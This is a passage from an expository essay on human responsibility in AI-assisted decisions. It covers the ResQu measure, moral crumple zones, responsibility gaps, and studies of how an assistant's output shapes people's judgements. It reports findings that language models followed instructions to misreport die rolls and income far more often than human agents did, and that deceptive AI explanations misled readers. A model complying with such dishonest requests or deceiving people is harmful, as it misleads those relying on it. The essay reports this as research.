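A councillor who overrules one label in five scores 0.72, and one who overrules one in twenty scores 0.29, so the score is not the share of verdicts changed.

When the person makes the final choice, the numerator can also be written as H(X, Y) − H(Y), where X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's label and H(X, Y) is their joint entropy. Two later papers on the model mistakenly print H(X) in place of H(Y).

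### What the score misses

Suppose the assistant labels 80% of arguments correctly and makes its mistakes equally often with both labels. One councillor reads the documents, overrules the assistant exactly when it is wrong, and gets every verdict right. Another overrules one label in five at random and gets 68% right. Both councillors score 0.72. A third ignores the assistant, tosses a coin, and gets the maximum score of 1.

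A councillor who spends an hour checking each argument and finds the assistant right every time scores 0, the same as one who approves every label unread. A councillor who always reverses the assistant's label also scores 0, because anyone who knows the label can predict the verdict.

The careful checker scores 0 because the formula counts only what the person adds beyond the machine. If both have good reasons for the same verdict, the machine gets the credit. We could equally start from the councillor's choice. The councillor makes the final decision, so no uncertainty remains once that choice is known, and by the same reasoning the assistant contributed nothing. A low score for the person therefore doesn't mean that the machine deserves the rest of the credit.

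An older measure gives a very different result. It depends on how many other things would have had to change for a person's action to make the difference. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When seven councillors vote 4–3 for closure, each of the four could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In a 5–2 vote, one other supporter would have had to switch first, so each of the five has a responsibility of 1/2. A single councillor with an assistant and the power to decide could always have given the other verdict, so their responsibility is 1 even if they copy every label. ResQu gives the same councillor 0 because copying the labels makes their verdicts predictable.

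Douer and Meyer reject the older measure for their purpose because it applies to one known past event, while designers need an average over many future ones. That is a fair reason, but averaging limits ResQu's use in assigning blame. The café owner is complaining about one vote, and an average over hundreds of others can't show whether the colleague should have checked that one. The model also depends on people and machines behaving consistently over time. Douer and Meyer advise caution with the scores where this isn't true, as with a councillor who is still learning when to trust the assistant.

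### When the machine is better than the person

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume that the operator has some independent information, knows how good the machine is and combines the two perfectly. Such an operator never overrules the machine at random, so the score is easier to interpret here than for real behaviour.

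Douer and Meyer's main result is that a rational operator's responsibility falls as the machine improves. Responsibility drops below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. Responsibility is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only veto it, as long as there is enough time to do either. They conclude that simply demanding a human "in the loop" can be misleading and futile.

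Their model has an exception for cases where the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, and so set different thresholds for calling something a target. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the operator's responsibility is below 10% when the thresholds are similar, but between 40% and 50% when one is more than ten times the other. The operator has good reason to rely less on a more capable machine if it was designed around different priorities. Similarly, a councillor who cares more about the daily detour than the assistant's makers do should give its label "unsafe" less weight, even if it estimates decay far better than the councillor could.

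### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones. A light also showed whether a classification system had classified the item as defective. Each student worked with two systems, one that was right about 87% of the time and one about 69%. The researchers varied how much the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped, so that half of the students were about as accurate on their own as the better system, and the other half about as accurate as the worse one.

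A second experiment gave 30 less accurate students two equally capable systems. One was set to weigh mistakes the same way the students' pay scheme did. The other was tuned so strongly toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

In the table, the predicted score is what a perfectly rational person would have, and the measured score comes from the students' actual choices. The last column shows how much the students thought they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

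| Student | System | Predicted | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, similar priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

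Across these six averages, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98, and measured and felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94. The model therefore ranks the situations well. It predicts the size of the score much less well when weak judges have a strong assistant. These judges scored 46% and 43%, where a rational person would have scored 12%. Group averages also can't show whether each student had an accurate sense of their own contribution.

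Less accurate students with the accurate system overestimated their own ability. They scored higher because they took on more causal responsibility, but they would have made better decisions if they had ignored the rectangles and obeyed the light. A council that set a minimum ResQu score for its members might also get worse decisions as a result.

Douer and Meyer's measure of "subjective responsibility" is also narrower than its name suggests. They based it on three questions about whether students had used the system's indications, had relied on them more than on their own abilities, and could have done as well without them. These questions are about contribution, and someone can think they contributed little and still feel answerable. The only question that used the word "responsible" was whether a human aided by such a system remains responsible for the classification. Average agreement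 ranged from 4.0 to 5.9 out of 7 and was lower for the better system.

The students' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed. If this also holds for evaluating arguments, an assistant that merely sounds competent could make a councillor feel less involved in the verdict. The experiments didn't test that, because the system showed a red or green light, with no wording that could sound competent.

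### Two thousand litres of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's score with the blame people assigned at a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each milk container alerts the control room when the container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full container is empty.

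The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators said they could judge from memory whether a container was empty with about 90% accuracy. Even if an operator believes after an alert that the container is still full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to look inside an empty one costs 750 shekels. For an operator who suspects a false alarm, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking. Operators do best if they always obey the alert, which gives them a ResQu score of zero.

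The researchers then described a case to five people at the factory. During a busy morning, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, was out of the room. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. A shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor.

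Douer and colleagues compare this to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their situation. That may be part of the explanation, but the supervisor also had an argument, because the operator could have called the supervisor, who knew that the container was full. The calculation compares obeying the alert only with a 15-minute inspection, and a phone call would have taken far less time. Five people judging one story can't show how common such judgements are. The case does show how someone can be the obvious person to blame despite having had almost no influence on the outcome.

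The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. Douer and Meyer point out that designers often keep people in the loop to handle unexpected events, even though those people may be unable to do so. The driver of Uber's test car, the only person charged over the pedestrian's death, is arguably an example, although the driver was at fault for looking away from the road. The colleague who voted to close the footbridge would be a clearer example if the council had told members to follow the assistant and given them only two minutes to read its advice.

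### Responsibility gaps

In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person gets blamed, but philosophers have also worried that there might be nobody to blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn while they are in use create a *responsibility gap*. The makers can't foresee what such a machine will do and the operator can't control it, so it seems unfair to blame either, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

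Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of four gaps. All four could occur at the footbridge.

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the mistaken closure, because everyone behaved reasonably given what they knew.
- Moral accountability: the colleague can't explain to the café owner why the verdict seemed right, because the reasons were the assistant's.
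- Public accountability: the council can't give residents or an auditor a proper account of how it reached the decision.
- Active responsibility: before anything goes wrong, nobody sees it as their job to make sure that the assistant doesn't drop arguments.

The first gap concerns blame after the event, and philosophers disagree about how much it matters. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts them into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who think they exist but needn't concern us much, and those who are concerned but disagree about whether anyone can fill them. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is more optimistic and challenges the pessimists. It seems possible to live with some gaps in culpability. When a storm brings down a well-built bridge, nobody may be to blame, and people accept this as bad luck, but they find it harder to accept a council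 that closes a path and can't explain why.

One reply is that people can close the gaps by assigning duties in advance. Before using the assistant, the council could require the seller to test how often the assistant misses arguments and to publish the result. It could also assign a clerk to compare the assistant's list of arguments with the documents, and require the councillor to explain the verdict to residents without the assistant's help. Tomašev and colleagues make such arrangements part of their definition of intelligent delegation, which includes clear roles and boundaries. They worry particularly about long chains of agents, each passing work to the next. Each agent may carry out any instruction that doesn't break an explicit rule, without asking whether it makes sense, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain. They want agents to stop and question an ambiguous request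 or ask a human to confirm it.

Nyholm and Lang, with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, propose something similar for medical AI whose workings doctors can't inspect. They think those involved should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for outcomes they aren't strictly to blame for. People already do this, for example when a dog owner apologises and pays for damage that nobody could have prevented.

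Assigned duties can do much to close the last three gaps. If the clerk has to check the list of arguments, the clerk is actively responsible for it, and if the councillor has to explain the verdict, residents will get an explanation or at least find out that the councillor doesn't have one. But a duty can't make someone blameworthy for an error they had no way of finding, and it doesn't give anyone more influence over the verdict. If the clerk has thirty agenda items to check in an hour, the council has only decided in advance whom to blame. To avoid creating a new moral crumple zone, the council has to give each person the time, information and authority that the duty requires.

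Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the belief that new technical or legal tools can close responsibility gaps by themselves. They also reject "fatalism", which treats the gaps as a new and insoluble problem, and "deflationism", which dismisses them as a false one. They would rather design the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control, so that it fits people's reasons and abilities. This goes further than a list of duties, but making an exchange with the assistant easier to explain can also make it harder to say who caused the result.

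### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating can change how people behave as well as how others judge them. In the main test in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

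| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number, such as "if it shows 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| By choosing an example data set for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were similar in the first experiment, where the 597 participants included delegation groups that had to delegate, and the second, where the delegation groups among the 801 participants could choose. The dial may make the contrast look somewhat sharper than it is, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and someone who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. Still, the differences are large. Köbis and colleagues explain them by moral cost, because a person who writes "if it shows 2, report 6" has to spell out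 the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

The same thing could easily happen with arguments. A councillor who wants the footbridge closed might never write that sound beams are rotten, but might ask the assistant for "the strongest possible case for closure". The assistant could then exaggerate the decay without the councillor having told it to lie.

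Language models take instructions in ordinary words, so the researchers also had 390 people write instructions for a human and for a model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for the human.

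The larger difference was in how the agents carried out the instructions. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. The language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but a dishonest user is unlikely to add one. A council that replaces a clerk with an AI assistant may therefore lose someone who would have refused to write a misleading summary.

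None of this shows that people felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers, so their explanation in terms of moral cost is an inference from behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegating may depend on whether it lets people avoid stating a selfish choice or makes them commit to a plan before the game begins.

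*Hiding Behind Machines* reports an experiment whose results suggest that delegating a task to a machine may also help people avoid punishment. Some participants could delegate to another person and others to an algorithm. The researchers gave the algorithm the same error rate as the people in the room, so that any difference would come from the type of delegate rather than its performance. The finding is compatible with the harsh judgements at the cheese factory, because the operator there pressed the button in person. Handing an act to a machine may well have the opposite effect on blame from carrying out a machine's advice.

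### The same duty with different screens

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people who report illegal content to an online platform must explain why they think it is illegal and declare that they are acting in good faith. The duty to give reasons remains theirs, however much an assistant helps. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of that help affects the report.

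One study analysed reports from 450 people in Germany, each of whom saw a feed of twelve invented posts, two of which were illegal under German law. Participants had to find the right legal category, explain their choice and recommend what the platform should do. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested category with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several categories. For everyone with AI help, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

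| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right category when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right category when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against were far more likely to choose the right category. When it was right, the difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage was greatest when the wrong category was plausible, such as incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred, and smallest when it was irrelevant. In the second design, the AI's errors appeared as stronger arguments for the wrong category, and some of the other categories had only weak or placeholder arguments. This may have made the task easier or harder than it would be with a real assistant that argued every side equally well.

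Participants had the same duty in both designs, although the machine's influence differed. A person who followed the single wrong suggestion had to explain their choice in the same way as a person who had compared the alternatives. The study can't show whether they felt differently about their responsibility. Sekwenz and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt in control, whether they had felt responsible for the outcome and whether they had just been following the AI, but didn't report the results.

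Two trained raters scored the explanations for legal coverage, proportionality, depth and overall quality. The scores didn't differ reliably between the designs, or between people with AI help and people without it. They also weren't reliably worse when the AI had been wrong. A platform that judged the reports by how well people justified them would have had little chance of distinguishing people who had weighed the law from those who had accepted a mistaken suggestion.

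## What the assistant should show: questions, evidence, reasons or a verdict

In their study of platform reports, Sekwenz and colleagues found that the form of the AI's help affected how often people caught its mistakes. An assistant that has examined the footbridge argument could show the councillor anything from a question to a verdict. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how far they lead the councillor towards a conclusion.

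| Output | At the footbridge | What the councillor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Did the engineer measure the decay?" | Find the answer and decide what it means for the argument |
| Search results | Links to the inspection report and some news stories | Read them and pick out what matters |
| Quoted evidence | The report's sentence on decay in the beams | Judge what the sentence shows |
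| Reasoning | "Two of the six beams have decayed, which supports the engineer" | Check whether the reasoning holds |
| Verdict | "The argument supports closure" | Accept or reject it |
| Verdict with confidence | "The argument supports closure (80%)" | Accept or reject it, with a number to lean on |

### Sending the hard sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared most of these outputs on a fact-checking task. They wanted to know how people can supervise AI systems that are more accurate than they are. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

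The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain what they show about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of valid runs that produced that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 valid runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

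The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People who signed up online and worked without AI help were right in 75.1% of their ratings. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the other 1,638 to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small gain of about 30 correct answers.

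Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the 62% cut-off and to measure the gain, so the gain may look slightly larger than it would on new sentences. Routing also requires the AI to be less confident when it is wrong, and Xu and colleagues later found almost no gain from routing on a wider mix of tasks. If a council used routing on arguments, the assistant's confidence would determine which parts of an argument the councillor looked at.

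### Ten versions of the same help

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences on which people were already better than the AI. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone who had help also saw warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows most of the groups. "No clear change" means the difference from having no help could easily be due to chance.

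| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
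| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only help that clearly improved overall accuracy on these sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One chart's caption gives the starting figure as 69.3%, but the results for right and wrong AI verdicts fit 67.3%.) Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, a loss estimated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. These raters relied too much on the AI, and their gains and losses largely cancelled out.

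A quotation gives the rater something to judge without giving them a conclusion to adopt. It can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right passage and then misread it. So a councillor could reasonably let an assistant search for evidence even if its verdicts aren't worth following.

Choosing the quotations still gives the assistant influence. Raters who saw only the search results had much of the same material, but not the AI's selection. They spent the longest on each sentence without becoming clearly more accurate, so much of the benefit seems to have come from the selection. Jain and colleagues had trained their AI to look for evidence on both sides, but an assistant biased toward closure could quote only the passages about decay. Ought's film-review experiment showed how convincing a quotation can be out of context.

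Raters who saw the two opposing outputs were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help, although the difference could be chance. That is worse than might be expected, since arguments for and against helped people in the platform study. But these raters had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so shorter and better arguments might have helped more.

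Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Those who saw the reasoning and the verdict still followed the AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants, however, rejected more wrong advice when they got both rewards and immediate feedback. Jain's raters apparently had a reward but no feedback on each sentence, so the feedback may have mattered more, though the tasks were very different.

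### When raters get better

The researchers also wanted a majority answer on each sentence from people who had seen the evidence, so they opened another round to all their raters, and 264 took part. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these majority answers with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters with no help got 74.1% of their individual ratings right on the same sentences. The group behind the 91.3% figure, who saw the evidence, had got 75.1% of theirs right.

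In the later round, showing the evidence no longer clearly helped. Showing everything, including the verdict and the confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters. A council that tests its assistant's display on new members might therefore choose one that makes its experienced members less accurate.

The study covers only one step of evaluating an argument. Raters judged whether a sentence was true, but never whether several true sentences supported a conclusion. The councillor can learn from quoted evidence that two beams have decayed, but still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to close the footbridge.

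### What reasons add to a verdict

Reasons can make a wrong verdict more harmful. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people each made 20 judgements about news headlines. A wrong label from an AI misled them more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it stood alone. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may argue for it less persuasively, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

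Other explanations may help people judge better for themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. Most explanations only justify the AI's choice. In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw the contrasting kind became better at making decisions on their own, and their accuracy with the AI didn't suffer. An assistant might guess that the councillor trusts the engineer because of the thirty bridges, and explain why experience with new road bridges is little help in judging old timber. If it guesses wrong, its explanation will address a belief the councillor doesn't hold.

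Many models also write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its verdict, even if it reads like one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text affected later ones. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written about simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

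Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a sentence and four earlier ones, and participants picked which of the four it depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Many readers would instead pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the figure was still in the problem.

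The test concerns how the models used the text, which doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound. The councillor can still treat the assistant's reasoning as an argument and check each step against the inspection report. But reading it is a poor way to find out why the assistant recommended closure, or whether it would have done so anyway.

### Questions in place of explanations

A question seems to leave more of the reasoning to the person answering it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. The study compared no feedback, an AI's explanation of its assessment, and the same information phrased as a question. People who got questions were the best at recognising flawed statements.

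Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces a screen from the experiment. The screen shows a statement that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity, citing the repeal of one British equality bill. The AI asks whether one bill's failure means that all other government action would fail too. According to Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*, a similar question about violent video games helped 70% of participants spot an overgeneralisation, while half accepted the reasoning when the AI presented it as a statement.

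The system in this experiment was always correct, so it only asked about real flaws. A real assistant would sometimes ask about a flaw that wasn't there, and the experiment can't show whether people would notice. The improvement was in how people judged flawed statements. An assistant could produce the same improvement by making people suspicious of everything, so it's equally important to know how they judge sound arguments after a sceptical question.

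People may also not want the questions. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) presents a tool that highlights suspected fallacies on web pages, suggests searches and offers questions to think about or discuss. In a study with 18 users, it made some more attentive, and some of its questions broadened their views. Others disliked it because it didn't suit their reasons for reading or how they liked to think. The highlighting is also a kind of verdict, because it marks a passage as flawed before readers have read the question.

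### Hints about fallacies

Kutepova and Al-Khatib (2025), in *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection*, tested a chatbot that could give hints but was instructed never to say whether an answer was right. They divided short arguments into 20 sets of ten, each with seven fallacies and three sound arguments. Sixty people judged one set each without help. Another 20 people judged one set each while talking with the chatbot, which was built on GPT-3.5 and gave a hint if they typed "Hint".

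The researchers reported F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of arguments a person called fallacious that really were, and recall is the share of the fallacies that the person found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 score was 0.76 without the chatbot and 0.90 with it. However, someone who called all ten arguments fallacious would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.82, which is higher than the average without the chatbot. Readers can work out the underlying counts from the published scores for each set.

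| | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Always answering "fallacy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacies recognised | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| Sound arguments recognised | 54% | 63% | 0% |
| All arguments judged correctly | 67% | 85% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Two of the 20 people with the chatbot called all ten arguments fallacious, but the group as a whole recognised slightly more of the sound arguments than the people without help. That difference could be due to chance, so the clear improvement is in finding fallacies. Even with the chatbot, people rejected more than a third of the sound arguments. This would be a serious weakness in a council meeting, where far fewer than 70% of the arguments may be fallacious.

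It's also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the hints. People asked for one on only 22.5% of the arguments, and Kutepova and Al-Khatib suggest that some may have done better simply because they believed they had help. The researchers admitted people to the chatbot group only if they had done well on earlier tasks, while the other group consisted of students and recent graduates. The chatbot also asked people to say more when an explanation was short or unclear, which may have made them think harder. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and GPT-4o scored 0.92 when it judged the same arguments alone, although the researchers seem to have calculated some of the models' scores differently from the people's.

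### Generating critical questions

A councillor who wants questions about the engineer's argument could use Walton's six general ones, but a model can adapt them to the case. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built a test of how well models do this. They collected 220 passages from political debates and online discussions and produced about 5,000 questions, some by filling in templates based on Walton's schemes and others by asking a language model which questions someone should raise before accepting the arguments.

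Journalists and fact-checkers then labelled each question. A *useful* question has an answer that could challenge one of the arguments. An *unhelpful* question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of them, for example because everyone knows the answer. An *invalid* question can't challenge them, for one of five reasons.

| Fault | A question about the footbridge with this fault |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning is wrong | "If the engineer has designed thirty bridges, why are they all unsafe?" |
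| It has nothing to do with the text | "When does the council collect the rubbish?" |
| It introduces something new | "Would a ferry be cheaper?" |
| It would fit any text | "Is there any evidence for this?" |
| It isn't critical | "How many bridges has the engineer designed?" |

The labellers found 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. In a trial, two of them agreed moderately well (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rule against new material makes sense for a test because it stops models from making things up. But it might also count against "Does a rival contractor pay the engineer?", which could be the most important question about the footbridge.

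To test a model, the researchers have it write three questions about each of 34 passages, and each useful question earns a third of a point for that passage. Labelling every new question by hand would take too long, so a program looks for an earlier question that asks for the same information and copies its label. The researchers also tried having models label the questions directly, but those labels barely agreed with people's judgements (the agreement score was never above 0.1).

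Of the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of useful questions, at about 57%. Questions without a match counted as not useful, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Some models relied heavily on a few templates. About half of the questions from two Qwen models asked how the speaker addressed some related matter or what evidence the speaker gave for a claim. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably score higher now.

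*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team won a competition on the same task by having one model write eight questions about a passage and a second model pick the best three. For four of the eight questions, the first model's instructions included the passage's argument schemes. The team's best entry scored 67.6% after the organisers labelled the unmatched questions by hand.

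The second model added little. In a test with automatic scoring, 59.3% of the questions it picked were useful, compared with 55.9% of questions picked at random. A perfect chooser would have reached 93.5%, so the eight questions nearly always included three good ones. A council could therefore let the councillor choose from all eight. This would also give the councillor more control over the evaluation, though nobody has shown that a busy councillor would choose better than the model did.

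The scores measure whether a question could challenge an argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave it to future work to measure whether reading the question helps anyone evaluate the argument.

### Reasonable parrots

Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build "reasonable parrots" instead. These models still wouldn't understand their words, but they would help users practise critical thinking. Their contributions should fit the context (relevance), come with evidence (responsibility) and keep the conversation open (freedom).

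Musi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a child who asks ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT gave a plan and offered to write a speech. It didn't ask how old the child was or why they wanted the phone, and it gave no reasons against buying one. The proposed alternative is a conversation with four characters, all played by one model:

- The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points.
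- The Cynical parrot attacks the user's claims and arguments.
- The Eclectic parrot offers other points of view.
- The Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies and weak reasoning.

The researchers tried their instructions on three models. When the child said that all their friends had new phones, Claude's Aristotelian parrot identified an appeal to popularity. In the published example, Llama's version used only two of the four parrots. Musi and colleagues present only sample conversations and didn't test whether people think more critically after talking to the parrots. They argue that the parrots don't need perfect facts or flawless reasoning, because they are meant to improve the user's reasoning. That seems right for a question like "Why do you need a new phone?", but a parrot that wrongly identifies a fallacy could lead someone to abandon a good argument.

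The parrots also lead the user more than the proposal suggests. Claude's Cynical parrot asked whether the child really needed a phone or just wanted "the latest shiny gadget", wording that fairly clearly favoured the second answer. Its Eclectic parrot said that practical reasons might work better with parents. The child had asked how to persuade their parents, but the assistant shifted much of the conversation to whether the child needed a phone at all. This may be good for the child.

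### When a question steers

A question steers people as strongly as a verdict does if it has only one sensible answer and that answer settles the matter. For example, hardly anyone would say yes to "Should children cross a bridge that an expert calls unsafe?", and the question hides the issue of whether the expert is right.

A question can also imply a claim. "How long has a rival contractor been paying the engineer?" implies that there were payments, and a councillor who looks up the dates may never check whether there were any. Even a neutral question can affect what people believe, because they tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found in three experiments that this effect was weaker when people processed the information as questions, but didn't disappear. An assistant that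 repeatedly asks whether the engineer is biased might therefore make bias seem more likely without producing any evidence. This is a particular problem for the questions Walton treats as exceptions, where the person who raises the doubt is supposed to support it.

Steering is harder to notice when each question is fair but the selection is one-sided, as with the missing subtasks in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. For example, an assistant might ask five good questions about the engineer's reliability and none about the detour.

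A leading question can still be better than a verdict. The question about the British equality bill nearly gives the answer away, but it also shows readers the weak step, which they can check by thinking about it. If they then reject the argument, they understand why. A verdict of "invalid" alone would have given them nothing to check. The councillor is worse off when a question depends on facts they can't check, because they can only guess what the assistant is hinting at.

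"Did the engineer measure the decay?" is a good question because the councillor can find out, either answer is possible, and the answer will strengthen or weaken the engineer's argument. A council could test its assistant by showing the assistant's questions to people who haven't seen its verdict and asking them to guess the verdict. If they usually guess correctly even when the evidence is evenly balanced, the questions reveal the verdict. The councillor might then be better off seeing the verdict openly, next to the evidence, where it is easier to disagree with.

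## Who does which step, and in what order

Once a council has chosen what its assistant should show, it still has to decide which steps to delegate and whether the councillor works before or after the assistant.

### Four questions for each step

Four questions help to allocate a step:

- Can someone check the result cheaply?
- Does the step contain a value judgement?
- Can someone undo an error?
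- Does the councillor need to do the step to understand the verdict?

The question about understanding concerns the person, while the others reflect task features that Tomašev and colleagues list. A councillor can understand the verdict without searching the archive, but can hardly understand it without comparing the risk of collapse with the detour.

It takes seconds to check that a quotation appears in the inspection report, but checking that the assistant left nothing out means reading all forty pages. The councillor can correct any step until the vote, but only if someone notices the mistake. Missing a finding of decay is usually worse than missing a finding that the beams are sound, because a collapse is irreversible. However, a needless closure could also cause harm by sending children across a main road.

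| Step | Cheap to check? | Value judgement? | Can someone undo an error? | Needed for understanding? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
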